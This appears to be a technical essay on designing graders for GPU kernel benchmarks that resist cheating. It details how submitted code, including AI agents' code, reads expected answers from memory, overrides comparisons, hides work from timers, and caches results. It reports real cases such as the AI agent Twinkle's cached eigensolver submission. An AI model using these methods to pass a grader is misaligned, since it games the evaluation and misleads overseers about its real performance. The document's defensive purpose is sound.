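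In the toy grader, the candidate runs after line 3 computes the list `expected` and before line 7 uses it for comparison. If the grader keeps the list, the candidate can find it as a live object. If the grader deletes it, line 7 has nothing to compare with, and the old bytes may still be in memory.

GPU graders face the same conflict. The grader in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference's output allocated until the check is over. This prevents accidental reuse of that memory, but a deliberate search can still find the live tensor. Moving the answer can make things worse, because if a grader copies the expected output to the computer's main memory and frees the original, the candidate can search for the copy or be allocated the memory that held the original.

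The grader can erase the values before it frees them. This is what each choice does in the toy grader:

| What the grader does before line 5 | What the candidate might find | Can line 7 still compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps `expected` | The list, as a live object | Yes |
| Deletes `expected` | The list's old bytes, in freed memory | No |
| Overwrites the list, then deletes it | Nothing, unless `reference_sort` left copies | No |
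| Stores a fingerprint of the list, then overwrites and deletes it | The fingerprint | Yes, if the output must match exactly |

The fingerprint in the last row is a cryptographic hash, a short number that is easy to compute from the data but impractical to work backwards from. The grader hashes the candidate's output and compares the result with the fingerprint. This would work for sorting a long list, but not for a task whose answer is "true" or "false", because the candidate could hash both and see which one matches. It also doesn't suit most GPU kernels, since a legitimate difference in the last digit of one entry changes the whole hash. Rounding the entries first doesn't solve this, because two nearly equal numbers can round in different directions, and with two million entries, some almost certainly will.

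Encrypting the answer just moves the problem to the key, which the grader's process must be able to read.

The grader also has to erase intermediate results computed inside the reference implementation, but it has no pointers to them. It could instead request all of the GPU's free memory, including the gaps between tensors in use, and overwrite it. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB of memory and can write about 3.35 TB per second, so this would take about 24 milliseconds. That is short enough to do once per check, outside the timed run.

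PyTorch's debugging setting fills an uninitialised tensor with NaN when a program creates it. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.deterministic* (2023), this is "detrimental to performance". The setting takes effect only if the program has also enabled deterministic algorithms, which can slow down other operations. In a grader, the filling would usually happen during the timed run, because the candidate creates its output then. A kernel that adds two arrays reads two and writes one, so filling the output first adds about a third to its memory traffic. The setting therefore slows honest candidates and distorts the results most for simple, fast kernels.

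Erasing is useful for results the grader no longer needs, such as those left over from timing the reference implementation. It doesn't solve the problem with `expected`, because the grader still needs that value. A grader that erased `expected` would have to compute it again after the candidate returned, so it might as well compute it only then.

### Computing the reference last

This version of the toy grader does that:

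```
1  function grade(candidate):
2      data = new_random_list()
3      saved = copy(data)
4      start = clock()
5      output = candidate(data)
6      elapsed = clock() - start
7      expected = reference_sort(saved)   # the answer first exists here
8      if output != expected: return 0
9      return reference_time / elapsed
```

While the candidate runs on line 5, even a search of the whole address space would not find the answer, because the grader hasn't computed it yet. The change also adds almost no running time, since the reference implementation runs once in either order.

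Some published tasks already work this way. In a task that JustinTX uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the submitted code has to add two square arrays of random numbers. The checking function runs the reference implementation only after it receives the inputs and the submitted code's output. However, the file lists a fixed random seed for every test. Code that contained the seeds could generate the inputs and compute the sums before timing started, so the inputs need to be unpredictable as well.

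The reference implementation is still in memory, and the candidate could call it. This would give the correct output but take as long as the reference, so it couldn't show a large speedup. It could earn a reward for correctness, which in Tehrani and colleagues' scheme is up to about 0.55 for a candidate no faster than the baseline.

### What the candidate leaves behind

Changing the order keeps the answer out of memory during the call on line 5. But it doesn't undo anything the candidate did during that call, and some of the candidate's code may still be active when the answer appears on line 7.

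The candidate could stay active by returning an unfinished list and leaving a background thread running. The thread would wait for `expected` to appear and copy it into the output before line 8 runs. The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* used background threads to hide work from the timer, so models can already keep code running after a function returns. Waiting for the answer would take more planning than reading it from a frame.

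The returned object can also contain code. Some SOL-ExecBench agents returned special tensors that computed nothing until the grader compared them, after timing had ended. More seriously, the comparison can expose the answer. To evaluate `output != expected`, Python normally calls a method of the object on the left and passes it the object on the right. If the candidate wrote that method, the candidate's code receives the answer. The method can also pass the check without reading the answer, by returning a result that means the two are equal. SOL-ExecBench prevents this by accepting only ordinary PyTorch tensors, not instances of tensor subclasses.

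The candidate can also change what runs on line 7. If it replaces `reference_sort` with a function that returns [0, 0, 0] and then returns [0, 0, 0] itself, the outputs match. In the original toy grader, the reference finished before the candidate could change it. Running the reference last makes the answer harder to read but the reference easier to tamper with. This adds little risk in practice, because a grader that runs several tests in one process already runs the reference after the candidate from the second test onwards.

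Submitted code can tamper much more subtly than by replacing a function. It can change PyTorch settings that apply to the whole process, such as the precision of matrix multiplication. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports that candidates tried to change such settings, which can reduce the accuracy of the arithmetic or slow the reference down and so inflate the speedup. Its grader records the settings and restores them before timing the reference.

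Graders can check for some of the other leftovers:

- SOL-ExecBench monitors the number of active threads, and compares the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after the candidate runs.
- The source scan in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* rejects code that starts background threads or processes.
- METR discarded 17 KernelBench solutions that used CUDA streams, because it couldn't time them properly. Work on a second stream can also keep writing to the output after the candidate returns.

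A grader could also wait for all GPU work to finish, copy the output, and then compute the reference. A thread that later changes the original output would not affect the score, though it could still search for the copy and change that.

These checks run in the process they are supposed to protect, so the candidate could alter them too. *PyGPUBench* concludes that once any user code has run, "the entire python runtime becomes untrustworthy".

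### Checking the work without an answer

For some tasks, a grader can check an output without having the correct answer. A sorting task's output is correct if it is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Two short loops can check this, so the toy grader could do without `reference_sort`.

Matrix multiplication has a similar check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The candidate receives matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal A × B. The grader picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final vector with C times r. The grader never computes A × B, and multiplying a matrix by a vector takes much less computation than multiplying two matrices.

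For example, suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the candidate returns C = [[19, 23], [43, 50]].

```
r        B × r     A × (B × r)   C × r      result
(1, 0)   (5, 7)    (19, 43)      (19, 43)   match: error missed
(0, 1)   (6, 8)    (22, 50)      (23, 50)   mismatch: error caught
```

The error is in the second column, so the vectors that include that column, (0, 1) and (1, 1), catch it. The other two possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 0), miss it, so a vector chosen at random has a 1 in 2 chance of catching it.

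A wrong product has at most an even chance of passing. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. If C is wrong, at least one entry of A × B − C isn't zero. If every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies this nonzero entry, changing that one from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by a nonzero amount, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two choices.

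Repeating the test k times with independently chosen vectors reduces the chance that a wrong product passes every time to at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 tests. Each test takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, 20 tests take about 1 billion multiplications instead of 69 billion.

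The random choice makes the check fast. Chen proves that the number of steps in a check that is always right grows at least as fast as in the fastest possible matrix multiplication. If that number grows as n^2.25, the rate given in a 2026 OpenAI preprint that Chen cites, such a check needs at least on the order of n^2.25 steps, whereas Freivalds' test needs only on the order of n². Faster checks that make no random choice accept some wrong products. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, discuss a check that compares row and column totals, and give a 2 × 2 product that still passes after its columns are swapped.

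The grader must choose r after the candidate returns. If the candidate knew in the example that r would be (1, 0), it would need to get only the first column right. Even when r is chosen afterward, the candidate could predict it by reading or resetting the state of the grader's random number generator, which is in the same process. The grader should therefore get its random numbers from the operating system.

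### Rounding makes the test less sensitive

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. On a computer, A × (B × r) and C × r usually differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the hardware allows, because the two calculations round at different points. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency for outsourcing large matrix multiplication computation to a malicious cloud"* (2016) points out that rounding breaks the equation that a published scheme relied on to check a cloud provider's matrix products.

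The grader therefore has to allow some difference, and small errors can go undetected as a result. Suppose each entry of a correct 4,096 × 4,096 output has a random rounding error of about 0.001. Multiplying by r adds up about half of the entries in each row, so the total is typically off by about 0.001 × √2,048, or 0.045. The threshold has to be well above that for correct products to pass in every row. A single entry wrong by 0.05 would then usually pass, although an entry-by-entry comparison with a tolerance of 0.01 would catch it. More trials wouldn't help much. This weakness matters for kernels because some agents in SOL-ExecBench cheated by doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required, which tends to produce many small errors instead of a few large ones.

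Ji and colleagues improve the test by drawing the entries of r from a normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) instead of using 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then has zero probability of passing. With rounding, the probability p of passing one trial satisfies

p ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

Here ε is the difference that the grader allows. Each row of C has an error size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared errors, and σ is the largest of these. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below x. In the 2 × 2 example, the one wrong entry is off by 1, so σ = 1. If the grader allows a difference of 0.01, the error passes at most 0.8% of the time, compared with 50% for vectors of 0s and 1s. If the entry were off by only 0.01, the limit would be 68%. Ji and colleagues designed the test mainly for hardware faults, where large errors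 matter most.

Freivalds' test covers only matrix multiplication, and most kernel tasks aren't a single matrix product. A task may multiply two matrices, apply softmax and then normalise the result. To check the multiplication, the grader would need the candidate's intermediate product, but writing it to memory may use up the time a combined kernel is meant to save. For such tasks, computing the reference last is simpler and more sensitive.

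### The eigenvalue contest

In July 2026, a submission briefly took first place in a contest whose checker had no stored answer. GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, had asked for code that finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. Eigenvectors are directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If Q has the eigenvectors as its columns, and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a correct solution satisfies

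A × Q = Q × Λ  A = Q × Λ × Qᵀ  Qᵀ × Q = I

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. The checker tested all three identities at high precision. This suits the task better than comparing with a stored answer, because the same matrix has many correct answers. For instance, reversing the sign of an eigenvector gives another valid one.

The AI agent Twinkle wrote the submission on behalf of the programmer Matt Suiche, and explains how it worked in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. The submission scored 1.203 milliseconds, a geometric mean over 13 sets of matrices, compared with 7.100 for second place and 29.932 for Twinkle's fastest honest version.

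The contest's grader generated its matrices once, ran the submission untimed on copies of them to check the output, and then timed it on the same matrices in the same process. During the untimed run, the submission solved each problem properly and stored the result. During the timed run, it sampled 256 numbers from each set of matrices, recognised the set and returned the stored solution. The grader cleared one of the GPU's hardware caches before each timed run, but this did not affect the stored results, which were in a Python dictionary. Most of the remaining 1.203 milliseconds was spent recognising the input.

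Every check passed because the eigenvectors and eigenvalues were correct. The three identities can show that an output is right, but not when the submission computed it.

The submission read only results it had computed itself, so this case doesn't show that answer-free checks fail to stop code from reading the grader's answers. But removing the grader's answer isn't enough if the grader repeats its inputs, because the submission can save its own answer and reuse it. Twinkle recommends giving every timed call a matrix the submission has never seen. Secret seeds alone aren't enough, because the submission could store its result from the first timed call on a secret matrix and return it in all later calls. Twinkle also suggests looking for entries whose first call is much slower than the rest.

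The organisers' leaderboard no longer includes the cached submission. Suiche's remaining entry was in 27th place on July 13, at 39.976 milliseconds.

### Which methods close the channel

Deleting, hiding and erasing only make it harder for submitted code to read the answer, because a grader that will compare the output with a stored answer must keep that answer in some usable form. Storing a fingerprint instead can prevent the leak for tasks whose outputs are exact and hard to guess, provided the grader also erases everything the reference left behind.

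Computing the reference last would close the leak for almost any task if the grader stayed intact and every call had new, unpredictable inputs. Under the same conditions, checking the output without a stored answer would also close it, but only a few operations have such a check. Unlike computing the reference last, this method never produces an answer for a leftover thread to find, however long it waits. Neither method protects the checking code. A candidate that replaces the grader's final comparison with a function that always reports success can return a matrix of zeros and pass both.

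## What does a separate process close, and what does it leave open?

A grader can run the candidate in a worker process, which receives the inputs and sends back an output. The reference implementation, the expected output and the comparison stay in the grader's own process. Code in the worker then cannot find the answer by searching its own memory, or pass by replacing the comparison.

### Why Python code can't reach across

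For each process, the operating system keeps a table that translates the addresses the process uses into physical locations in memory. The processor's memory hardware applies that table to every read and write, and only the operating system can change it. The same address can therefore refer to different physical locations in two processes, and the grader's private data normally have no address in the worker. If code tries to use an address that isn't in its process's table, the hardware blocks the access and the operating system usually ends the process.

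Unlike Python's scoping rules, these tables also apply to compiled code, even if no one understands it. Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* put precompiled machine code in their submissions as text and loaded it at run time, which bypassed any review of the source. In a worker, such code could search all the memory it can address and still not find an answer that exists only in the grader.

This is the toy grader with a worker, leaving out the timing:

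```
     grader process                       worker process
1    data = new_random_list()
2    expected = reference_sort(data)
3    start_worker()
4    send(data)                           data = receive()
5                                         output = candidate(data)
6    output = receive()                   send(output)
7    stop_worker()
8    return output == expected
```

Suppose the random list is [3, 1, 2]. The worker receives those three numbers and returns [1, 2, 3]. As in the original version, `expected` exists while the candidate runs, but now it exists only in the grader. This is the worker's stack on line 5:

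```
module      the worker's script
            variables: candidate, data = [3, 1, 2]
               ^
               |  caller
candidate   running now
            variables: items = [3, 1, 2]
```

The candidate's caller is now the worker's script, which has no variable called `expected`. The garbage collector lists only the worker's objects, and `ctypes` reads only the worker's address space. A candidate that replaces a comparison function or changes a PyTorch setting affects the worker, not the grader.

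This protection depends on how the grader sets up the worker. A careless setup can put the answer in the worker's memory or give the worker permission to read the grader's memory.

### Start a new process instead of copying the grader

Python's standard `multiprocessing` module can start a process in three ways, according to the Python documentation's *multiprocessing* page:

- `spawn` starts a new Python interpreter, which inherits only what it needs to run its function.
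- `fork` copies the current process. The child begins "effectively identical to the parent process", with the same variables and open files.
- `forkserver` starts a separate server process, and copies that server whenever the program needs a new process.

If a grader computes `expected` and then forks, the child has its own copy of the answer. The child also inherits the call stack, so the simplest search, following the chain of callers from the candidate back to `grade`, still works. On Linux, `fork` was Python's default start method until version 3.14 replaced it with `forkserver`. The same grader code might therefore leak its answers on an older version of Python but not on a newer one, unless its author chose the start method explicitly.

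Ma and colleagues' SWE-fficiency benchmark, which also scans patches for stack searches, times each workload repeatedly. A patch could cheat by saving its result in the first run and reusing it in the rest. To prevent this, the benchmark deliberately copies the parent process, forking a new child from the same parent for each run. (The paper says `spawn` at one point, but its code and explanation use `fork`.) Anything a child saves in memory goes into its own copy and disappears when the child ends, so the next child starts from the parent's unchanged state.

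This stops caching between repetitions, but it would not hide an answer, because every child would start with a copy of any expected output in the parent. SWE-fficiency has no expected output to hide at this point, since it checks correctness separately with each library's own tests. Caching within a child is still possible. In the paper's pandas example, each child calls the workload five times and reports the total time, so a patch could compute the result once and reuse it for the other four calls.

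A new interpreter can also end up with the answers. With `spawn`, the child imports the grader's main script, so if that script computes expected outputs as it loads, the child computes them too. Giving the child its own small script, without the reference implementation, avoids this.

### Send the inputs and nothing that leads to the answers

*SOL-ExecBench* compiles and runs each submission in its own worker subprocess. This stops one submission from affecting the next, and the benchmark can discard a worker that crashes or runs for more than 300 seconds. But the benchmark prepares the reference outputs elsewhere and transfers them to these workers. If the outputs are in a worker's memory while the submission runs, the submission can search for them just as it could in a shared process.

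Answers can easily reach the worker by accident. If the grader stores each test's input and expected output in one object, passing that object to the worker copies both.

Some secrets lead to the answers indirectly. A worker with the grader's random seed can generate later inputs in advance. `multiprocessing` also gives each child process its parent's authentication key, which lets a process connect to a manager, a server process that holds shared objects. If the grader kept its expected outputs in a manager, a worker that found the manager's address could use the key to request them.

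If submitted code runs in a new process, the grader's author at least has to decide what to send to it. *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation* (Berg, Krodinger and colleagues, 2026) describes making such decisions for Pynguin, a tool that writes tests for Python code. Pynguin originally ran its tests in threads, and its monitoring objects relied on memory that all the threads shared. To move the tests into a subprocess, the researchers had to divide these objects into ones that stay in the main process and ones that go to the subprocess. They did this to contain crashes, not to prevent cheating. A crash in compiled code then took down only the subprocess, so Pynguin could test up to 56.5% more modules from a set of 1,648.

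### Use another account without debugging rights

A process can request access to another process's memory from the operating system, as debuggers do. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page warns that a user can examine the memory of any of their own processes. A worker running under the grader's account might therefore be able to read `expected` with the operating system's permission.

Recent versions of Python make this kind of access more convenient. *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024) proposed an interface for debugging a Python program from outside, and Python 3.14 includes it. A program can now call the standard function `sys.remote_exec` to make another Python process run a script. The function can't override the operating system, however. On Linux, the calling process needs the right to trace the other process, according to the Python documentation's *Remote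 debugging attachment protocol* page.

The Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* lists the checks for accessing another process's memory. The two processes must have matching user and group IDs, or the one requesting access must have a right called CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A worker that runs under a different account from the grader and lacks that right fails this check. The worker's account must not be root, the administrator's account, because root often has the right.

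Many Linux systems have a further restriction from Yama, a security module. By default, Yama lets a process attach a debugger only to its own descendants, so the grader can debug the worker but the worker can't debug the grader. This is useful but isn't a substitute for a separate account:

- Yama restricts attaching to a process, but not some milder kinds of access. Under the same account, the worker may still be able to read the grader's environment variables, which programs often use to store keys and settings.
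- An administrator can switch the restriction off. The Python documentation gives a command for doing so, along with a container option that grants the debugging right, and warns that disabling the restriction is only for trusted environments. A developer who once used either of these to debug a grader may have left it in place.

A separate account also lets the grader use ordinary file permissions to keep the worker away from its files.

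### Share no memory, open files or GPU handles

The operating system can map the same physical memory into two processes, which lets them exchange large amounts of data quickly. The `multiprocessing` module supports this with shared numbers and arrays. The worker can read anything in shared memory, so the grader must not put the answer in a buffer it uses to share the input, either before the worker starts or while it is running.

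If the grader opens a file of expected outputs and then forks, the child can read that file even after switching to an account that isn't allowed to open it. This is because Linux checks file permissions when a process opens a file, and a forked child inherits the files its parent already has open. Starting the child with `spawn` instead avoids passing on unnecessary open files.

Sharing GPU memory between processes can also expose the answers. CUDA lets one process give another a handle to a block of GPU memory, which avoids copying a large tensor through main memory. But the handle covers the whole block that CUDA allocated, and PyTorch often divides a block among several tensors. A handle meant to share only the input can therefore expose an expected output stored in the same block. Copying the input through main memory is slower but safer, and can be done before timing starts.

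### Accept results only as plain data

Python programs usually exchange objects by pickling them, converting them into bytes that another process can turn back into objects. This is unsafe when the sender runs untrusted code. The Python documentation warns that malicious pickle data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling". A candidate could use a pickled result to run its own code in the grader, which holds the expected output.

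In `multiprocessing`, queues automatically pickle every object, and a pipe's `recv` method automatically unpickles whatever arrives, which the documentation calls a security risk unless the program can trust the sender. Berg and colleagues use dill, a library that extends pickle to more kinds of objects. That is reasonable for a tool meant to contain accidental crashes, but a grader for untrusted code shouldn't do the same.

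The documentation suggests signing pickled data to detect tampering. Signing doesn't help when the candidate runs in the worker, because the worker would need the signing key and the candidate could read it there.

A grader can instead accept only raw bytes and interpret them itself. In the earlier matrix example, a valid result is exactly 8,388,608 bytes long. The grader reads up to that many bytes, rejects any other length, and treats the bytes as numbers in a fixed format. It must take the shape and number format from the task, not from the worker. For the toy grader, a short text containing three integers is enough.

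Accepting only plain data from the worker also blocks some tricks that still work when the grader shares a process with the submitted code and computes the reference last. The worker can't pass the grader a tensor that delays its computation until the comparison, or an object with its own comparison method. A background thread in the worker can't change the numbers once the grader has its own copy.

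### A coordinator, a worker and a checker

These conditions are easier to meet if the grader has three parts, each in its own process:

| Process | What it does | What it must not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Makes the inputs, starts and stops the worker, and passes on its output | Expected outputs, or objects from the worker |
| Worker | Runs the candidate | Expected outputs, keys, or rights over the other two processes |
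| Checker | Runs the reference implementation and compares the outputs | Any of the candidate's code or objects |

One test then goes like this:

1. The coordinator makes new random inputs and keeps a copy.
2. It starts a new worker under a restricted account and sends it the candidate's code and the inputs.
3. The worker runs the candidate and sends back the output as bytes.
4. The coordinator checks the length of the output, then stops the worker and everything the worker started.
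5. The coordinator sends the saved inputs and the output to the checker.
6. The checker runs the reference implementation, compares the two outputs and records the result.

Two processes would be enough to keep the answer away from the candidate, as in the toy grader above. The third process limits the damage from a mistake in the grader. The coordinator handles messages from untrusted code, so a bug in its message handling is a likely way for an attacker to get in. Taking over the coordinator would expose the inputs but not the expected outputs. The checker should record the score itself, since a compromised coordinator could otherwise change it.

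According to the `multiprocessing` documentation, ending a process doesn't end the processes it has started. A candidate could leave one of these running to slow down later tests or to look for leftover data while the checker works. To prevent this, the coordinator can run each worker in its own container and stop the container, which ends every process inside it. It should stop the container only after receiving the complete output, because stopping a process while it is sending a message can corrupt the message.

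### GPU memory that one process leaves for another

GPUs have address tables too, and processes normally can't read one another's GPU memory while it is in use. On NVIDIA hardware, a service called MPS lets several processes run work on one GPU at once. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes these processes' GPU address spaces as "fully isolated" on Volta and later GPUs. On older GPUs, MPS processes share one address space, and NVIDIA warns that a kernel that reads beyond its own data can get another process's data without causing an error.

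Data can also leak through freed memory. Operating systems erase main memory before giving it to another process, but GPUs and their drivers haven't always erased GPU memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes several attacks that recovered data from GPU memory after the program that wrote it had ended. The usual fix is to fill the memory with zeros before reusing it, and vendors have patched many of these leaks.

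*CUDA Leaks* (2013) describes a flaw in NVIDIA GPUs that let one process read memory belonging to another. The flaw was in how the GPUs handled register spilling, in which a kernel that needs more registers (the GPU's fastest storage) than are available puts the extra values in main GPU memory. In an example where the victim process had allocated 32 MB, two rounds of the attack leaked 64 KB.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*. They examined local memory, a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units. On affected GPUs, a kernel could read what another process's kernel had left there, even from a different container. The attack needs no special rights, and the code for it can be shorter than ten lines. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, gives a later account of AMD's response. Except for AMD,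 the table shows the position in early 2024:

| Vendor | Did LeftoverLocals affect its GPUs? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Drivers from May 2024 onwards offer a protective mode, which is off by default |
| Apple | Yes; the M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
| Qualcomm | Yes | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, some models | A fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
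| NVIDIA | No, according to the company | None needed |
| Arm | No, according to the company | None needed |
| Intel | Not on the two GPUs tested | No reply to the researchers |

The Intel result doesn't show that all Intel GPUs are free of leaks. The 2024 survey describes an earlier leak in an Intel integrated GPU, which failed to clear registers and shared memory when switching between programs.

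Some kernel competitions run on AMD's data-centre GPUs, including those where Baslak and colleagues tested KernelGuard. AMD's protective mode prevents processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. An administrator has to switch it on, and AMD expects it to reduce performance where several processes would otherwise share the GPU.

Such a leak wouldn't necessarily give a candidate the whole answer. Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered about 5.5 MB per kernel launch on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, less than the 8 MiB matrix in the earlier example, and much of the data a matrix kernel keeps in local memory is pieces of its inputs. But a partial leak can be enough. They reconstructed another user's chatbot responses by stealing the input to the model's last layer, which fit in local memory, and computing that layer themselves with public weights. A candidate could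 similarly use a leaked intermediate result from late in the computation to skip most of the work.

The three-process design avoids this problem if the checker starts only after the worker has ended. Until then, no process has computed the answer for these inputs, so the GPU has no answer to leak. As in a shared process, this works only if the inputs are new each time. A grader that needs to run the checker and worker at the same time can put them on different GPUs.

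### Flaws in drivers and hardware

Process separation is only as reliable as the operating system, drivers and hardware that enforce it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) broke this separation on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They used a hardware fault called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows. Code with no special rights changed bits in the GPU's address tables to gain access to other processes' GPU memory, then took full control of the computer.

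The attack works only when the GPU's error correction is off. Error correction can slow this type of GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that leave it off by default. They didn't test data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the H100, and knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on that memory.

A model trying to speed up a kernel is unlikely to do anything like this by accident. The attack required detailed knowledge of how the driver places its tables in memory, whereas reading `expected` from a stack frame takes a few lines of ordinary Python. Still, some models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests attacked systems outside their task, so graders for the most capable models need some protection against deliberate attacks. Keeping drivers up to date and using error correction take little effort. Running the worker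 on a separate computer gives more protection because the worker and the checker then share no operating system, driver or GPU, though the network connection between them still needs protection.

### What a separate process doesn't stop

The most common violations in *SOL-ExecBench*, low-precision arithmetic and patched timing functions, occurred even though the benchmark runs each submission in its own subprocess. A candidate can do both without leaving the worker. Several other kinds of cheating also survive the separation:

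- A candidate can return a memorised answer if the inputs are fixed or the seeds are public, or a constant if the correct output hardly depends on the input.
- A candidate can save its own result and reuse it, as the eigenvalue submission did. Starting a new worker for each call clears its memory, but a result saved to disk survives if the next worker can read the same files. The grader should therefore give each worker a clean file system, and each timed call a new input.
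- A candidate can read an answer file if the worker's account has access to it. The agents that opened the `admin` folder in Roth and colleagues' tests needed no access to another process's memory. The worker should see only the files it needs, and the same applies to network access if someone has published the solutions.
- A candidate can falsify its running time if the clock is in the worker. In SWE-fficiency, each child process measures its own duration and reports it to the parent. Separate memory protects the parent's copy of that number, but can't show that the number was right when the child sent it.

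## How can fast code be timed when it runs apart from the grader?

The main objection to running candidates in a separate process is that it makes them hard to time, which is why the version of the toy grader with a worker process left out the clock. A GPU kernel may finish in a few microseconds, while a message between two processes can take ten times as long. A clock in the grader would then measure mostly the messages, and the candidate can tamper with a clock in the worker.

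### Why the timer has to be where the kernel starts

When a program launches a kernel, the CPU only adds it to a queue and carries on, so a CPU clock can't directly measure when the GPU started or finished. The program can instead place markers called CUDA events in the queue, one before the kernel and one after it. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the difference is the kernel's running time. The resolution is about 0.5 microseconds, according to NVIDIA's *6.15. Event Management*, a page of the CUDA documentation.

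Two rules on the same page tie events to a process. First, an event and the queue it goes into must belong to the same CUDA context, which is the state a program keeps on the GPU, including its memory and loaded kernels. Each process normally has its own context. Second, processes can share an event only if the program has switched off the event's timing. A grader in another process can therefore use a shared event to learn that a kernel has finished, but not how long it took. The timing events have to be in the process that launches the kernel, as *PyGPUBench* says.

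But these rules apply only to the clock. CUDA events don't need the expected output, so a worker can time its own kernel without ever receiving `expected`, even if the objection is a good reason to run the clock in the candidate's process. The remaining problem is how to trust a time measured in a process that the candidate can alter, or how to measure it accurately from outside.

### Repeating the run until the messages stop mattering

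Suppose a kernel takes 5 microseconds, and it takes 50 microseconds in total to tell the worker to start and to hear that it has finished. The grader uses an ordinary clock in its own process:

| Runs per request | Time in the kernel | Time on the grader's clock | Average per run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 µs | 55 µs | 55 µs | 1,000% |
| 100 | 500 µs | 550 µs | 5.5 µs | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50 ms | 50.05 ms | 5.005 µs | 0.1% |

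If t is the kernel's running time, c the communication time and n the number of runs, the average measured time is t + c/n. Keeping the error to at most 1% therefore takes 1,000 runs in this example. The grader can reduce the error further by timing an empty request and subtracting the result, so that only variation in c adds error. Timing with CUDA events also requires repeated runs, because 0.5 microseconds is a tenth of this kernel's running time.

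Repetition doesn't remove overhead that occurs in every run. If the CPU needs 8 microseconds to launch a kernel that runs for 5, the GPU sits idle part of the time and the average is 8 microseconds. The simplest fix is to time a larger task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence changed some problem sizes in KernelBench v0.1 because kernel launches took up a disproportionate share of the measured time.

Repeating a run also lets the candidate cache results, as in the eigenvalue contest, so all 10,000 runs need different inputs. An H100 can move about 17 MB to or from its main memory in 5 microseconds, so 10,000 separate sets of inputs and outputs could take up as much as 170 GB, but the card has only 80 GB. The grader can use a smaller pool of inputs in random order, but then the candidate can store the result for each input and reuse it.

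Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast the candidate can recognise an input. Looking up a memory address takes well under a microsecond. Recognising an input by its contents means reading numbers from the GPU, which will often take longer than running a 5-microsecond kernel. Giving each input a new address therefore protects very short kernels fairly well, but does little to protect slow ones, such as the eigenvalue task.

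A candidate that receives many inputs at once can also combine them. In February 2026, a grader for a GPU MODE contest timed 15 calls as a group and divided the total by 15, which let a submission do the work for all 15 in one call. In *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, nataliakokoromyti proposed timing each call separately and waiting for the GPU to finish after each one. The proposal estimated that this would add 5 microseconds per call. When another contributor tried it on a genuine kernel, the measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, so the grader was mostly timing its own overhead.

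That contributor also suggested a faster check. The grader computes a short fingerprint of some of the output as soon as each call returns, and again after the last call. If the fingerprint has changed, the submission filled in the output late. The check raised the measured time only to about 26.6 microseconds. It assumes that all the work is on one stream, and it can miss changes outside the part of the output it samples.

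A grader with an outside clock can't easily copy either approach, since handing out the inputs one at a time would add the 50 microseconds back to every run. It could define the task as processing the whole batch, which would make combining the inputs legitimate. Or it could make each input depend on the previous output, so the candidate has to finish one run before starting the next. Skipping a run would then make every later output wrong, and the grader would need to check only the final one. But rounding errors would build up along the chain, and the reference implementation would have to run all 10,000 steps too.

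### Timing a whole framework from outside

Large AI systems already contain such chains, because each kernel's output feeds the next step of the computation. Huang and colleagues use this in RealisticTritonBench, whose 31 tasks come from accepted code changes in PyTorch and in vLLM and SGLang, two frameworks for running language models. The model being tested writes a Triton kernel, and the benchmark puts it into the framework in place of the original.

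For speed tests, a separate client program sends requests to a language model running in that framework. It measures the time until the first token (a word or part of one) arrives and the average time for each token after that. These times are long enough that communication between processes barely affects them. They also include work on other streams or in background threads, because the client waits for the response. If the submitted code reused a stored result from an earlier step, that result would be wrong for the next step, and errors would soon appear in the model's text.

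This design also keeps the answers away from the candidate. The framework has no reference output while it serves requests. A test in another process checks that the language model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark hasn't dropped. The frameworks' own unit tests run first, and such tests normally compute the expected output in the same process as the kernel. A candidate could copy the output there, but it would then fail in the framework, where there is none to copy. Huang and colleagues argue from the design that the benchmark neutralises all three families of exploit that *SOL-ExecBench* lists, but they don't report an experiment with cheating kernels.

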